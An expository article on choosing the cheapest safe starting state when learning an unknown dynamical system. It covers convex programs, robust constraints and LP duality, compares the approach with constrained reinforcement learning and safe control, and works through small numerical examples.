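# Choosing the cheapest safe query when learning an unknown system

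## Background: experiments that must not fail, and the optimisation they need

Suppose a team has built a robot and has its weights and motor settings on paper, but no exact figures for friction, wear and small assembly errors. The team can predict only roughly how the robot will move. To learn more, it has to put the robot in a starting position, let it run and record what happens. From some positions the robot may hit a wall, and which ones those are depends on facts the team does not yet have. In *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems*, Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues (2023) ask where to start such a robot so that each run narrows the uncertainty about its motion, while the robot is certain to stay inside a region fixed in advance. Starting positions can also differ in cost, and the problem of the cheapest safe query is to find the least expensive one that is certain to be safe.

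The team needs some prior knowledge of the robot's motion. Without any, for every start there would be a possible law of motion that quickly carries the robot out of the region, so the team could never run a first experiment.

### Systems, states and trajectories

A dynamical system is a rule for how something changes over time. In discrete time the clock moves in steps $t = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$ The state $x_t$ is a list of $n$ numbers that describes the system at step $t$, and a function $f$ turns each state into the next:

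$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t).$$

Applying $f$ repeatedly to a starting state $x_0$ produces the trajectory $x_0, f(x_0), f(f(x_0))$ and so on. The equation has no control input. It describes a system that runs by itself, or a machine whose controller follows a fixed rule, since $f$ can include the controller.

In a linear system the rule is multiplication by an $n \times n$ matrix, $x_{t+1} = A x_t$, and learning the system means finding the $n^2$ entries of $A$. Take a cart on a track, with position $p$ and velocity $v$. In each step the cart moves by $v$, and friction leaves a fraction $a$ of the velocity:

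$$\begin{bmatrix} p_{t+1} \\ v_{t+1} \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & a \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} p_t \\ v_t \end{bmatrix}.$$

The cart starts at position 0 with velocity 1. If $a = 0.5$, its positions are 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, and it never gets past 2. If $a = 0.9$, they are 0, 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on, approaching 10. With a wall at position 5, the cart is safe if $a = 0.5$ but crashes on the seventh step if $a = 0.9$.

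### Polyhedra, ellipsoids and convexity

Before computing anything, the team has to write down where the system may go (the safety region) and what it already knows about $A$. A polyhedron is the set of points that satisfy a finite list of linear inequalities and equations. If the cart must stay between positions −5 and 5 at a speed of at most 2, the safety region is a rectangle, which is a polyhedron described by four inequalities: $p \le 5$, $-p \le 5$, $v \le 2$ and $-v \le 2$.

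Knowledge of $A$ can take the same form, with each entry of the matrix as one coordinate. In a numerical example from Ahmadi and colleagues, $A$ is a $4 \times 4$ matrix with every entry between −4 and 4. The set of possible matrices is then a box in 16 dimensions, defined by 32 inequalities.

An ellipsoid is a stretched or squashed ball. It consists of all points $\bar a + Pu$, where $\bar a$ is the centre, $P$ is the matrix that stretches or squashes the ball, and $u$ is any vector of length at most 1. For matrices, the simplest ellipsoid contains every $A$ within a distance $\gamma$ of a best guess $A_0$. The distance is the Frobenius norm of $A - A_0$, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between entries.

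The shape determines which combinations of errors are allowed. If each of the 16 entries may be off by up to 1, the box includes a matrix in which all 16 are off by 1, which lies at distance 4 from the guess. An ellipsoid of radius 1 excludes that matrix and allows any single entry to be off by 1 only if the other fifteen are exactly right. A box therefore suits separate tolerances on separate parts, while an ellipsoid suits errors that are unlikely to all be at their worst together.

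Both shapes are convex, which means that the straight segment between any two points of the set lies within the set. A function is convex if the chord between any two points of its graph never runs below the graph. A convex optimisation problem minimises a convex function over a convex set. In *Convex Optimization*, Boyd and Vandenberghe prove that if a point in such a problem has a lower value than all its neighbours, it has a lower value than every other allowed point. An algorithm can therefore stop when it finds no improvement nearby. Boyd and Vandenberghe separate easy problems from hard ones by whether they are convex, rather than by whether they are linear.

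### Linear, second-order cone and semidefinite programs

A convex cone is a set that contains every sum of its members and every nonnegative multiple of them. A conic program minimises a linear function $c^{\mathsf T} x$ subject to the condition that $Gx - h$ lies in a given cone, where the matrix $G$ and the vector $h$ are data. Because the objective is linear, all the curvature of the problem comes from the cone. According to Nemirovski's survey *Advances in Convex Optimization*, just three families of cones cover an extremely wide range of convex problems.

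A linear program uses the cone of vectors with no negative entry, which amounts to a list of linear inequalities:

$$\text{minimise } x_1 + x_2$$
$$\text{subject to } x_1 \ge -1,\; x_2 \ge -1.$$

The allowed region is a quarter-plane, and the best point is its corner, with value −2.

In a second-order cone program, the length of a vector that depends linearly on $x$ may not exceed a linear function of $x$:

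$$\text{minimise } x_1 + x_2$$
$$\text{subject to } \sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2} \le 1.$$

Here the region is a disc, and the minimum is $-\sqrt{2}$, about −1.41.

Semidefinite programs have a matrix in the constraint. Its entries depend linearly on $x$, and it must be positive semidefinite, which means that it is symmetric and that $z^{\mathsf T} M z \ge 0$ for every vector $z$:

$$\text{minimise } x_1 + x_2$$
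$$\text{subject to } \begin{bmatrix} x_1 & 1 \\ 1 & x_2 \end{bmatrix} \text{ positive semidefinite}.$$

For this small matrix, the condition is equivalent to $x_1 \ge 0$, $x_2 \ge 0$ and $x_1 x_2 \ge 1$. The minimum is 2, at the point (1, 1).

Every linear program is also a second-order cone program, and every second-order cone program is also a semidefinite program. For instance, placing a linear program's inequalities along the diagonal of a matrix turns it into a semidefinite program. Solving the more general form takes more computing time, so the conversion is worthwhile only when it is needed. Interior-point methods approach the solution through the inside of the allowed region. The table gives Nemirovski's formulas for the number of arithmetic operations these methods need for each further digit of accuracy, leaving out constant factors. The last column evaluates the formulas for 100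 variables.

| Program with $n$ variables | Operations per digit | Example with $n = 100$ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, $m$ inequalities | $(m+n)^{3/2}\, n^2$ | 28 million ($m = 100$) |
| Second-order cone, $m$ constraints on vectors of lengths $k_i$ | $m^{1/2}\, n\,(mn + n^2 + \sum k_i)$ | 30 million ($m = 100$, all $k_i = 100$) |
| Semidefinite, matrices of sizes $k_i \times k_i$ | $(\sum k_i)^{1/2}\, n\,(n^2 + n\sum k_i^2 + \sum k_i^3)$ | 2 billion (one $100 \times 100$ matrix) |

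The figures are rough, and the one for second-order cone programs assumes that the user has already computed certain matrix products. Still, they suggest that going from linear to second-order cone constraints adds little work, while a large semidefinite constraint can multiply the work by about seventy. Nemirovski reports that in practice a good implementation reaches high accuracy in some 30 to 50 iterations, almost regardless of the number of constraints. The main limit is the time per iteration, because each one solves $n$ linear equations in $n$ unknowns. Beyond about 10,000 variables this takes too long unless most coefficients are zero, which is usually true of real linear programs but not of semidefinite ones.

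Safe learning uses all three kinds of program. *Learning Dynamical Systems with Conic Optimization* (Ahmadi, 2022) uses a linear program when a linear system must stay safe for one step, a second-order cone program when a nonlinear system must stay safe for one step, and semidefinite programs for longer runs.

### Tractable and NP-hard problems

A problem is tractable if some algorithm solves every instance in a time that grows no faster than a polynomial in the instance's size, meaning the amount of data that describes it. For problems with continuous variables, the time may also grow polynomially with the number of digits of accuracy. Nemirovski explains that, in practice, a computer ten times as fast lets a polynomial method solve instances larger by a constant factor in the same time, but lets an exponential method solve instances larger by only a constant amount.

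Tractability concerns worst-case running time, which can differ from running time in practice. The simplex algorithm, which George Dantzig devised for linear programs in 1947, is fast in practice but takes exponentially many steps on some inputs. The first provably polynomial method for linear programs came about thirty years later and was far slower on real problems. In 1984 Narendra Karmarkar found the first algorithm that was both provably polynomial and fast in practice, and interior-point methods grew out of his work. All three kinds of conic program are tractable when their variables are bounded in size.

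A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield a polynomial-time method for every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Nobody has found such a method for any NP-hard problem, and most researchers believe that none exists (the conjecture that P differs from NP). Minimising a general quadratic function under general quadratic constraints is NP-hard.

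A hard optimisation problem can look much like an easy one. Boyd and Vandenberghe give the example of choosing lamp settings to light a surface in a room as evenly as possible. The problem stays easy if we require that no ten lamps together use more than half of the total power. It becomes extremely difficult if we instead require that no more than half of the lamps be on, because choosing which lamps are on is a discrete choice, and the set of allowed settings is no longer convex.

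### Constraints that must hold for every possible system

An ordinary linear constraint has the form $a^{\mathsf T} x \le b$ with known coefficients $a$. A robust constraint has uncertain coefficients, about which one knows only that they lie in some set $U$, and the inequality must hold for all of them:

$$a^{\mathsf T} x \le b \quad \text{for every } a \in U.$$

Each member of $U$ contributes one ordinary inequality in $x$, and $U$ usually has infinitely many members. For the cart, the position two steps after the start is $p + (1 + a)v$. If the fraction $a$ of velocity left after friction can be anywhere between 0.5 and 0.9, staying short of the wall at that moment requires $p + (1+a)v \le 5$ for every $a$ in that range.

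The feasible set is still convex, since the intersection of any number of convex sets is convex, but a solver needs a finite list of constraints. For the cart, the expression is linear in $a$, so its largest value occurs at an end of the range, and the two inequalities $p + 1.5v \le 5$ and $p + 1.9v \le 5$ imply all the others. Similarly, a linear expression over a bounded polyhedron is largest at one of the corners. Listing corners is hopeless as a general method, however, because a box of $4 \times 4$ matrices has $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ of them and a box of $10 \times 10$ matrices has $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$.

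It is better to read the robust constraint as a condition on the worst case: the maximum of $a^{\mathsf T} x$ over $U$ must be at most $b$. When $U$ is an ellipsoid, this maximum has a formula. Boyd and Vandenberghe show that the constraint is equivalent to

$$\bar a^{\mathsf T} x + \lVert P^{\mathsf T} x \rVert \le b,$$

a single second-order cone constraint. The first term is the value at the centre of the ellipsoid and the second is a safety margin. With $\bar a = (1, 1)$, an uncertainty of radius 0.5 and $x = (3, 4)$, the value at the centre is 7 and the margin is 2.5, so the worst case is 9.5. For a general polyhedron no such formula is available, and the tool is duality.

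### Linear programming duality

Consider this linear program, in which $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the unknowns:

$$\text{maximise } a_1 + a_2$$
$$\text{subject to } a_1 + 2a_2 \le 4,\quad 3a_1 + a_2 \le 7,\quad a_2 \le 2.$$

The point (2, 1) satisfies all three inequalities and gives the value 3. Adding 0.4 times the first inequality to 0.2 times the second gives $a_1 + a_2 \le 1.6 + 1.4 = 3$, which proves that 3 is the maximum.

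Other multipliers also give valid bounds. One third of the second inequality plus two thirds of the third again has $a_1 + a_2$ on the left, but the right side is now $11/3$, which is true and less sharp. The search for the multipliers with the lowest bound is itself a linear program, the dual of the original one:

$$\text{minimise } 4y_1 + 7y_2 + 2y_3$$
$$\text{subject to } y_1 + 3y_2 = 1,\quad 2y_1 + y_2 + y_3 = 1,\quad y_1, y_2, y_3 \ge 0.$$

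Weak duality means that every allowed choice of multipliers gives an upper bound on the maximum. Strong duality means that the best of these bounds equals the maximum, whenever the maximum exists. Second-order cone and semidefinite programs also have duals, but Nemirovski notes that guaranteeing equality for them requires an extra condition, such as a point strictly inside the cone.

Now let the three inequalities on $a_1$ and $a_2$ describe an uncertainty set $U$, and require $a_1 x_1 + a_2 x_2 \le b$ for every member of it. By strong duality, a given $x$ meets this requirement exactly when there are numbers $y_1, y_2, y_3 \ge 0$ with

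$$y_1 + 3y_2 = x_1,\quad 2y_1 + y_2 + y_3 = x_2,\quad 4y_1 + 7y_2 + 2y_3 \le b.$$

These conditions are jointly linear in $x$ and $y$, so a linear program can include them directly. Ahmadi describes this step as turning a min/max problem into a min/min one, because the original minimisation over $x$ contained a maximisation, and the new problem is a single minimisation over $x$ and $y$. There is one multiplier for each inequality that describes $U$, so the box of $4 \times 4$ matrices needs 32 multipliers for each robust constraint, in place of 65,536 corners.

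## What counts as the cheapest safe query

The choices a robust constraint allows depend on its uncertainty set. In safe learning, that set shrinks as experiments rule out systems, so a starting state that is too risky now may be safe later. Ahmadi and colleagues track the set of possible systems and the set of safe starting states, and use both to define the cheapest safe query.

### Possible systems and safe starting states

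Let $f_\star$ be the true law of motion, which the learner does not know. The learner starts with an uncertainty set $U_0$, which contains every system consistent with its prior knowledge, and assumes that $f_\star$ is in this set. In a query, the learner puts the system in a state $x$ and records the next $T$ states, where $T$ is the horizon.

After $k$ queries, from the states $x_1, \ldots, x_k$, the learner keeps only the systems that would have produced exactly the observed trajectories:

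$$U_k = \{ f \in U_0 : f^{(t)}(x_j) = f_\star^{(t)}(x_j) \text{ for } t = 1, \ldots, T \text{ and } j = 1, \ldots, k \}.$$

Here $f^{(t)}$ means $f$ applied $t$ times. Each new query adds equations and removes none, so $U_{k+1} \subseteq U_k$. The true system satisfies all the equations, so it is in every $U_k$.

The state has to remain in the safety region $S$. For a single system $f$, let $S^T(f)$ be the set of starting states from which $f$ stays in $S$ from step 0 to step $T$. The $T$-step safe set after $k$ queries is the intersection of these sets over all systems that are still possible:

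$$S_k^T = \bigcap_{f \in U_k} S^T(f).$$

Since $f_\star$ belongs to $U_k$, every starting state in the safe set is in fact safe. When a query rules out some systems, the intersection runs over fewer sets, so the safe set keeps all its states and may gain more, which gives $S_k^T \subseteq S_{k+1}^T$.

### Longer and shorter horizons

For any fixed set of possible systems, a longer horizon can only shrink the set of safe starting states, because a system that stays in $S$ for three steps has also stayed there for two. So $S_0^{T+1} \subseteq S_0^T$ before the first query. Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues (2020) stated that $S_k^{T+1} \subseteq S_k^T$ for every $k$ in *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems from Short Trajectories*, the first version of the work. But the inclusion can fail once there are data, because longer trajectories also reveal more about the system.

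For example, let the state be a pair $(p, q)$ that must stay in the square $|p| \le 1$, $|q| \le 1$, and let the system move it to $(bq, p)$. The learner knows that $b$ lies between −2 and 2, and the true value is 0.5. From $(0.5, 0)$ the system goes to $(0, 0.5)$ and then to $(0.5b, 0)$. After watching only the first step, the learner has learned nothing about $b$ and must still keep $|q|$ at or below 0.5 in the next query. If it also watches the second step, it can work out $b$ and knows that every state in the square is safe for two steps.

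If safe learning is possible with horizon $T$, it is also possible with every shorter horizon. The learner can replace one run of $T$ steps with $T$ one-step runs, starting each from the state the previous one reached. Each restart is safe because the original starting state was safe for all $T$ steps under every system that still fits the data. So proving that safe learning is impossible for $T = 1$ proves that it is impossible for every horizon. However, the learner may need more runs if they are short, and each adds to the total cost.

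A one-step guarantee is useful only if someone can stop or reset the system after one step. *Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization* (Lu, Zinkevich and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of a system with two coordinates, where only the first has a limit, which is 1. At each step the new first coordinate is half the old one plus the old second coordinate, and the operator sets the new second coordinate. From $(0.5, 0)$, the operator sets the second coordinate to 1, and the system moves to $(0.25, 1)$, which is allowed. At the next step the first coordinate will be 1.125, which is over the limit, whatever the operator does.

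### When learning counts as safe and complete

Ahmadi and colleagues require a sequence of queries $x_1, \ldots, x_m$ to meet two conditions:

1. Safety: $x_k \in S_{k-1}^T$ for every $k = 1, \ldots, m$.
2. Learning: $\lVert f(x) - f_\star(x) \rVert \le \bar\varepsilon$ for every $f \in U_m$ and every $x \in S^T(f_\star)$.

The index $k-1$ in the safety condition means that each query must be safe given the information the learner has when making it. A query that fails this test does not qualify, even if later data show that it was harmless.

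The learning condition requires every system that is still possible at the end to predict the next state to within a chosen tolerance $\bar\varepsilon$, but only at states from which the true system is safe. The 2020 version instead required the remaining systems to be close to $f_\star$ as a whole. For linear systems, exact learning means that $U_m$ contains a single matrix.

The learner cannot check the learning condition because it depends on the unknown system $f_\star$. It can instead check a stricter condition that uses only known quantities, which is that no two systems in $U_m$ differ by more than $\bar\varepsilon$ anywhere in $S$. If this holds, so does the learning condition. If no sequence of any length meets both the safety condition and the learning condition, safe learning is impossible for the given region, prior knowledge and horizon.

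### The total cost and the greedy problem

Starting the system at $x$ costs $c(x)$, which is never negative on $S$. For the robot, this could be the time and labour of setting it up in a certain position. Ideally, the learner would minimise the bill for the whole sequence:

$$\text{minimise } \sum_{k=1}^{m} c(x_k) \text{ over all } m \text{ and all } x_1, \ldots, x_m \text{ that meet both conditions.}$$

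The learner cannot solve this problem in advance. The second query has to lie in $S_1^T$, which depends on how the true system moves from $x_1$, and the learner will know that only after making the first query. One could instead look for a rule that assigns a next query to every possible record of observations, and judge the rule by its highest total cost over all systems in $U_0$. Searching over such rules is a far larger problem than choosing a list of points.

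Ahmadi and colleagues therefore replace the total-cost problem by a greedy one, which the learner solves afresh in each round:

$$\text{minimise } c(x) \text{ subject to } x \in S_{k-1}^T.$$

The solution is the cheapest safe query in round $k$. The data gathered so far fully determine the problem. Whether a computer can solve it efficiently depends mainly on how simple the safe set is to describe. Because the safe set never shrinks from one round to the next, the cost of the cheapest safe query never rises.

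The greedy problem ignores how much information a query provides and how many queries will follow, though both affect the total cost. The cheapest query may therefore teach the learner nothing. Adding a fixed fee to every query changes none of the greedy choices, but it adds more to the total for a plan with many queries than for a plan with few.

### An example with one unknown number

Suppose the state is a single number and the system multiplies it by $a$ at each step, $x_{t+1} = a x_t$. The learner knows only that $a$ lies between −2 and 2. The safety region is the interval from −1 to 1, and a query at $x$ costs $1 - x$, so starting further to the right is cheaper.

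After one step the state is $ax$, whose size can reach $2|x|$. A starting state is therefore one-step safe if $|x| \le 1/2$, and the cheapest one-step safe query is $1/2$. After two steps the state is $a^2 x$, whose size can reach $4|x|$, so the cheapest two-step safe query is $1/4$. The $T$-step safe set runs from $-2^{-T}$ to $2^{-T}$. With an unlimited horizon, only 0 is safe, because a system with $a = 2$ eventually carries every other starting state out of the interval. The last two columns of the table give the safe set for a learner that has learned $a$.

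| Horizon | Safe set before any query | Cheapest query | Its cost | Safe set if $a = 0.8$ | Safe set if $a = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 to 1 | −0.667 to 0.667 |
| 2 steps | −0.25 to 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −1 to 1 | −0.444 to 0.444 |
| 10 steps | −0.001 to 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.999 | −1 to 1 | −0.017 to 0.017 |
| Unlimited | only 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 to 1 | only 0 |

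With a one-step horizon, the learner starts the system at 0.5. If the next state is 0.4, then $a = 0.8$ and learning is complete, at a total cost of 0.5. All of $S$ is now safe, and a second query at 1 would have zero cost, but there is nothing left to learn. A first query at 0 would reveal nothing, since the system stays at 0 whatever $a$ is, and any other safe first query lies between −0.5 and 0.5 and costs at least 0.5. The greedy rule is therefore optimal in this example, though it is not optimal in general.

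With an unlimited horizon, the only safe query is at 0, so safe learning is impossible even when the true value of $a$ is 0.8 and every starting state in $S$ is safe forever.

The cheapest query also lies on the edge of the safe set. A system with $a = 2$ that starts at 0.5 lands exactly on the limit of 1, so a small error in placing it could push it past the limit. If the placement can be off by 0.01, the learner should aim for 0.49, at a cost of 0.51. Leaving such a margin requires a safe set with some width in every direction, which is why Ahmadi and colleagues want their inner approximations to have that width.

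### Query cost and safety cost

In constrained reinforcement learning, by contrast, "cost" usually measures harm or danger. An agent learns by trial and error to collect reward while keeping one or more costs within limits. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* uses this framework. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) defines the cost of a state $s$ as $\max(h(s), 0)$, where the function $h$ is positive exactly when a state breaks the safety rule, so the cost is the amount by which the state breaks the rule.

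In the one-number example, $h(x) = |x| - 1$. A query at 1 has a query cost of 0, but if $a = 2$, the next state is 2 and the safety cost is 1. A query at 0 has a query cost of 1 and can never incur a safety cost. Minimising the query cost therefore favours the riskier query in this example, and only the constraint $x \in S_{k-1}^T$ rules out unsafe queries.

The two fields also limit danger differently. Reinforcement learning usually constrains an average. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, the expected sum of costs along a run may not exceed a threshold, but a single run may exceed it. If 99 out of 100 runs have zero cost and one has a cost of 5, the average is 0.05, which satisfies a threshold of 0.1. *SB-TRPO* (2025) argues that a positive threshold is unsuitable wherever violations are unacceptable, and aims for zero cost instead. *A Survey of Constraint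 Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a stricter constraint, under which the accumulated cost must stay below the threshold with probability 1. Even with a threshold of zero, that constraint applies to the random runs of one system, whereas a query in $S_k^T$ has to be safe under every system in $U_k$.

A penalty is weaker still. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that an agent with a penalty of −100 for a collision may still choose to collide if it expects to gain more elsewhere. The one-number example shows how this happens. Suppose a designer drops the safety constraint, treats every $a$ between −2 and 2 as equally likely, and minimises the query cost plus $\lambda$ times the expected overshoot beyond the limit after one step. For $x \ge 1/2$ the expected overshoot works out to $(2x-1)^2/(4x)$, so the designer minimises

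$$1 - x + \lambda\, \frac{(2x-1)^2}{4x}.$$

If $\lambda$ is $4/3$ or less, the best starting state is 1, from which the system leaves the region with probability one half. For larger $\lambda$ it is

$$x = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{1 - 1/\lambda}}.$$

With $\lambda = 10$ this gives a starting state of about 0.527 and a 5% chance of leaving the region. With $\lambda = 100$ the chance is 0.5%. No finite penalty brings the starting state down to 0.5, where the chance is zero. The designer also had to assume a probability distribution for $a$, which the hard constraint does not require.

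### Choosing controls instead of starting states

Other work on safe learning takes the starting state as given and chooses how to steer. Dean, Tu and colleagues (2018), in *Safely Learning to Control the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator*, study a linear system with control inputs $u_k$ and bounded disturbances $w_k$:

$$x_{k+1} = A x_k + B u_k + w_k.$$

They begin with rough estimates of $A$ and $B$ and bounds on the errors. They then look for a controller that keeps the states and inputs within linear limits for every pair of matrices within those bounds and every allowed disturbance. They add random noise to the inputs and learn $A$ and $B$ from how the system responds. Because the noise is bounded, the controller can allow for it in advance. The cost in their problem is a quadratic function of the states and inputs, averaged over time. This cost measures how well the controller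 performs, which is a third meaning of the word.

Their search is a convex problem only because the starting state is known. They describe a controller by the system's responses to the starting state and to each disturbance, and the state at any step is the sum of these responses, each multiplied by the corresponding vector. If the starting state were also a variable, the formula would multiply two unknowns, and Ahmadi and colleagues point out that the problem would no longer be convex. Choosing the best controller and the cheapest starting state together is therefore harder than choosing either alone.

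The method of Dean and colleagues is also conservative. Any controller it finds is provably safe, but it may find none even when a safe one exists. *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2024) adds that even the best safe linear controller, which Dean and colleagues use as their benchmark, can be far worse than the best safe controller of any kind. According to *Safe Adaptive Learning-based Control for Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulators with Regret Guarantees* (2021), the method also does not use the data to improve the controller until learning ends. Ahmadi and colleagues object that the convex programs grow with the horizon, so the method cannot handle an infinite horizon. Dean and colleagues do state their problem for an infinite horizon, but that version has infinitely many variables, and they propose solving a finite approximation.

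Lu and colleagues had cooling Google's data centres in mind. The operator already knows one safe setting, for example fans and water flow set very high, which is expensive but keeps the air cold. The algorithm grows a ball of settings around that safe setting, such that any sequence of settings from the ball should keep the temperatures within limits. Their test model has five state variables and two controls, and a run lasts 20 steps of 30 seconds each.

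To test a ball, the algorithm searches for a system and a sequence of settings that together break a limit. This search is not convex and may stop at a local optimum, so failing to find a violation does not prove that none exists. Lu and colleagues also derive a formula that bounds the worst case for safety on average, but they prefer the search because they expect the formula to be too cautious.

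The choice between the two formulations depends largely on whether someone can put the machine in a chosen state before an experiment. A person can pick up a robot and move it, but a data centre runs day and night, and nobody can set its temperatures first. The safe set can also expand in control problems. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025), it can do so as data arrive and the set of possible dynamics shrinks, but the agent has to start in a known safe set and steer the system to places where a measurement is informative.

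### If the true system is outside the initial set

Every guarantee so far requires that $f_\star$ belong to $U_0$. Suppose the learner is sure that $a$ lies between −2 and 2, but $a$ is actually 3. The supposedly safe query at 0.5 sends the system to 1.5, outside the region. No system in $U_0$ fits this observation, so $U_1$ is empty and the learner discovers the mistake, but only after the system has left the region.

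Past runs that stayed safe give only limited evidence that the next one will. For example, suppose a system has two coordinates that evolve separately, one multiplied by $a$ and the other by $b$ at each step. A run from $(0.5, 0)$ tests only $a$, so it can go exactly as expected even if $b$ is 3. A run from $(0, 0.5)$ would then leave the safe region.

Measurement errors can cause the same failure later, because $U_k$ contains only the systems that match the data exactly. If $a = 0.8$ and the sensor reads 0.41 instead of 0.40, the learner concludes that $a = 0.82$ and rules out the true value. When the learner has a bound on the error, Ahmadi and colleagues replace the equations with inequalities. A reading of 0.41 with an error of at most 0.01 then leaves every $a$ from 0.80 to 0.84 possible. Safety then also depends on the error bound being correct.

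The learner can respond to the objection by choosing a larger $U_0$, but this raises the price of the cheapest safe query. If the learner allows for every $a$ between −4 and 4, the cheapest one-step query moves from 0.5 to 0.25, and even a system with $a = 3$ only reaches 0.75. The price of the query rises from 0.5 to 0.75. With a two-step horizon, the cheapest query moves from 0.25 to 0.0625, and its price rises from 0.75 to about 0.94. As the range for $a$ grows without limit, the safe set shrinks towards 0, where the learner can learn nothing.

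Someone also has to supply $U_0$, which may itself be risky. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds its first model of the dynamics from data that a separate controller gathers beforehand without safety constraints. Lu and colleagues assume a linear system with Gaussian noise and a safe setting that the operator already knows, although they say they assume no prior knowledge of the dynamics.

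The other option is to make $U_0$ probabilistic. Lu and colleagues estimate the system from data and draw a ball around the estimate that contains the true system with a chosen probability. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (2025) likewise requires only that the trajectories stay in the safe region with high probability, while the learner gradually extends a set of controls already known to be safe. The learner then doesn't need to be certain about the system, but some risk of an unsafe event remains. Lu and colleagues note that with random noise this risk compounds when one repeats the same run many times. If each run has an independent 0.1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 runs is 63%.

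## One-step safety in linear systems: a linear program

The greedy problem is easiest to solve when the system is linear and must stay safe for only one step. Ahmadi and colleagues show that a linear program then finds the cheapest safe query if the safety region and the initial uncertainty set are polyhedra and the query cost is linear. The program allows exactly the starting states that are safe given what the learner knows.

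### One worst case per facet

Let the safety region have $r$ facets, or flat sides, with one inequality for each:

$$S = \{x : h_i^{\mathsf T} x \le b_i,\; i = 1,\ldots,r\}.$$

The learner's prior knowledge consists of $s$ linear inequalities on the entries of $A$:

$$U_0 = \{A : \langle V_j, A\rangle \le v_j,\; j = 1,\ldots,s\}.$$

$\langle V, A\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries of $V$ and $A$. For example, the inequality $A_{12} \le 4$ has $v_j = 4$ and a $V_j$ with a 1 in row 1, column 2 and zeros elsewhere.

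After queries at $x_1, \ldots, x_k$, from which the system moved to $y_1, \ldots, y_k$, the set $U_k$ consists of the matrices in $U_0$ with $Ax_\ell = y_\ell$ for every $\ell$. A query at $x$ costs $c^{\mathsf T}x$. If $S$ is bounded, adding a constant keeps this cost nonnegative on $S$. The problem for the next round is

$$\text{minimise } c^{\mathsf T}x \text{ subject to } x \in S \text{ and } Ax \in S \text{ for every } A \in U_k.$$

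The last condition has to hold for every facet and every matrix, so the learner can treat the facets one at a time. For facet $i$, the worst matrix must not push the next state over the limit:

$$\max_{A \in U_k} h_i^{\mathsf T} A x \le b_i.$$

Different facets may have different worst matrices. Treating each facet separately does not make the condition stricter, because the original condition already covers every pair of a facet and a matrix.

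A linear programming solver cannot handle this condition directly, because the condition contains a maximisation and multiplies the unknown entries of $A$ by the unknown entries of $x$.

### Replacing each maximisation by multipliers

When $x$ is fixed, the expression $h_i^{\mathsf T} A x$ is linear in $A$. The coefficient of $A_{pq}$ is the $p$-th entry of $h_i$ times the $q$-th entry of $x$, so the coefficients form the matrix $h_i x^{\mathsf T}$. The maximisation is then a linear program in $A$, and its dual can replace it.

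Each prior inequality gets a multiplier $\mu_j \ge 0$. Each observation gets a vector $\eta_\ell$ of $n$ multipliers, because $Ax_\ell = y_\ell$ stands for $n$ equations. These can have either sign, since an equation stays true when both sides change sign. Suppose the multipliers reproduce the coefficients exactly:

$$h_i x^{\mathsf T} = \sum_{j=1}^{s} \mu_j V_j + \sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \eta_\ell x_\ell^{\mathsf T}.$$

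Then every $A$ in $U_k$ satisfies

$$h_i^{\mathsf T} A x = \sum_{j=1}^{s} \mu_j \langle V_j, A\rangle + \sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \eta_\ell^{\mathsf T} A x_\ell \;\le\; \sum_{j=1}^{s} \mu_j v_j + \sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \eta_\ell^{\mathsf T} y_\ell.$$

The right side no longer contains $A$. By strong duality, its smallest value over all allowed multipliers equals the worst case on the left.

The condition for facet $i$ therefore holds exactly when some choice of multipliers gives a value of at most $b_i$, and these multipliers join $x$ as variables of the outer problem. Each facet needs its own set, marked with a superscript $(i)$:

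$$\text{minimise } c^{\mathsf T} x \text{ over } x, \mu, \eta$$

subject to, for every $i = 1, \ldots, r$,

$$h_i^{\mathsf T} x \le b_i,$$
$$\sum_{j=1}^{s} \mu_j^{(i)} v_j + \sum_{\ell=1}^{k} y_\ell^{\mathsf T} \eta_\ell^{(i)} \le b_i,$$
$$h_i x^{\mathsf T} = \sum_{j=1}^{s} \mu_j^{(i)} V_j + \sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \eta_\ell^{(i)} x_\ell^{\mathsf T},$$
$$\mu^{(i)} \ge 0.$$

The first line keeps the starting state in $S$, and the other three together keep the next state there. Every constraint is linear because $x_\ell$ and $y_\ell$ are data from past queries, and the only unknown state, $x$, now multiplies the known vector $h_i$ instead of the unknown matrix $A$.

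| Variable | How many numbers | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | $n$ | The next starting state |
| $\mu_j^{(i)}$ | $rs$ | Weight of prior inequality $j$ in the safety proof for facet $i$ |
| $\eta_\ell^{(i)}$ | $rkn$ | Weights of the $n$ equations from observation $\ell$ in the same proof |

### Why the program is exact

If a state $x$ is feasible for the program, the multipliers give an upper bound on the next state that holds for every matrix in $U_k$, so $x$ is safe. Conversely, if $x$ is safe, each worst case is at most $b_i$, and by strong duality there are multipliers that prove it. The feasible values of $x$ are therefore exactly the states in $S_k^1$.

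Strong duality requires that the inner maximum exist. The set $U_k$ is never empty because it contains the true matrix. If $h_i^{\mathsf T} A x$ is unbounded above over $U_k$, no multipliers satisfy the matrix equation, so the program correctly rejects $x$.

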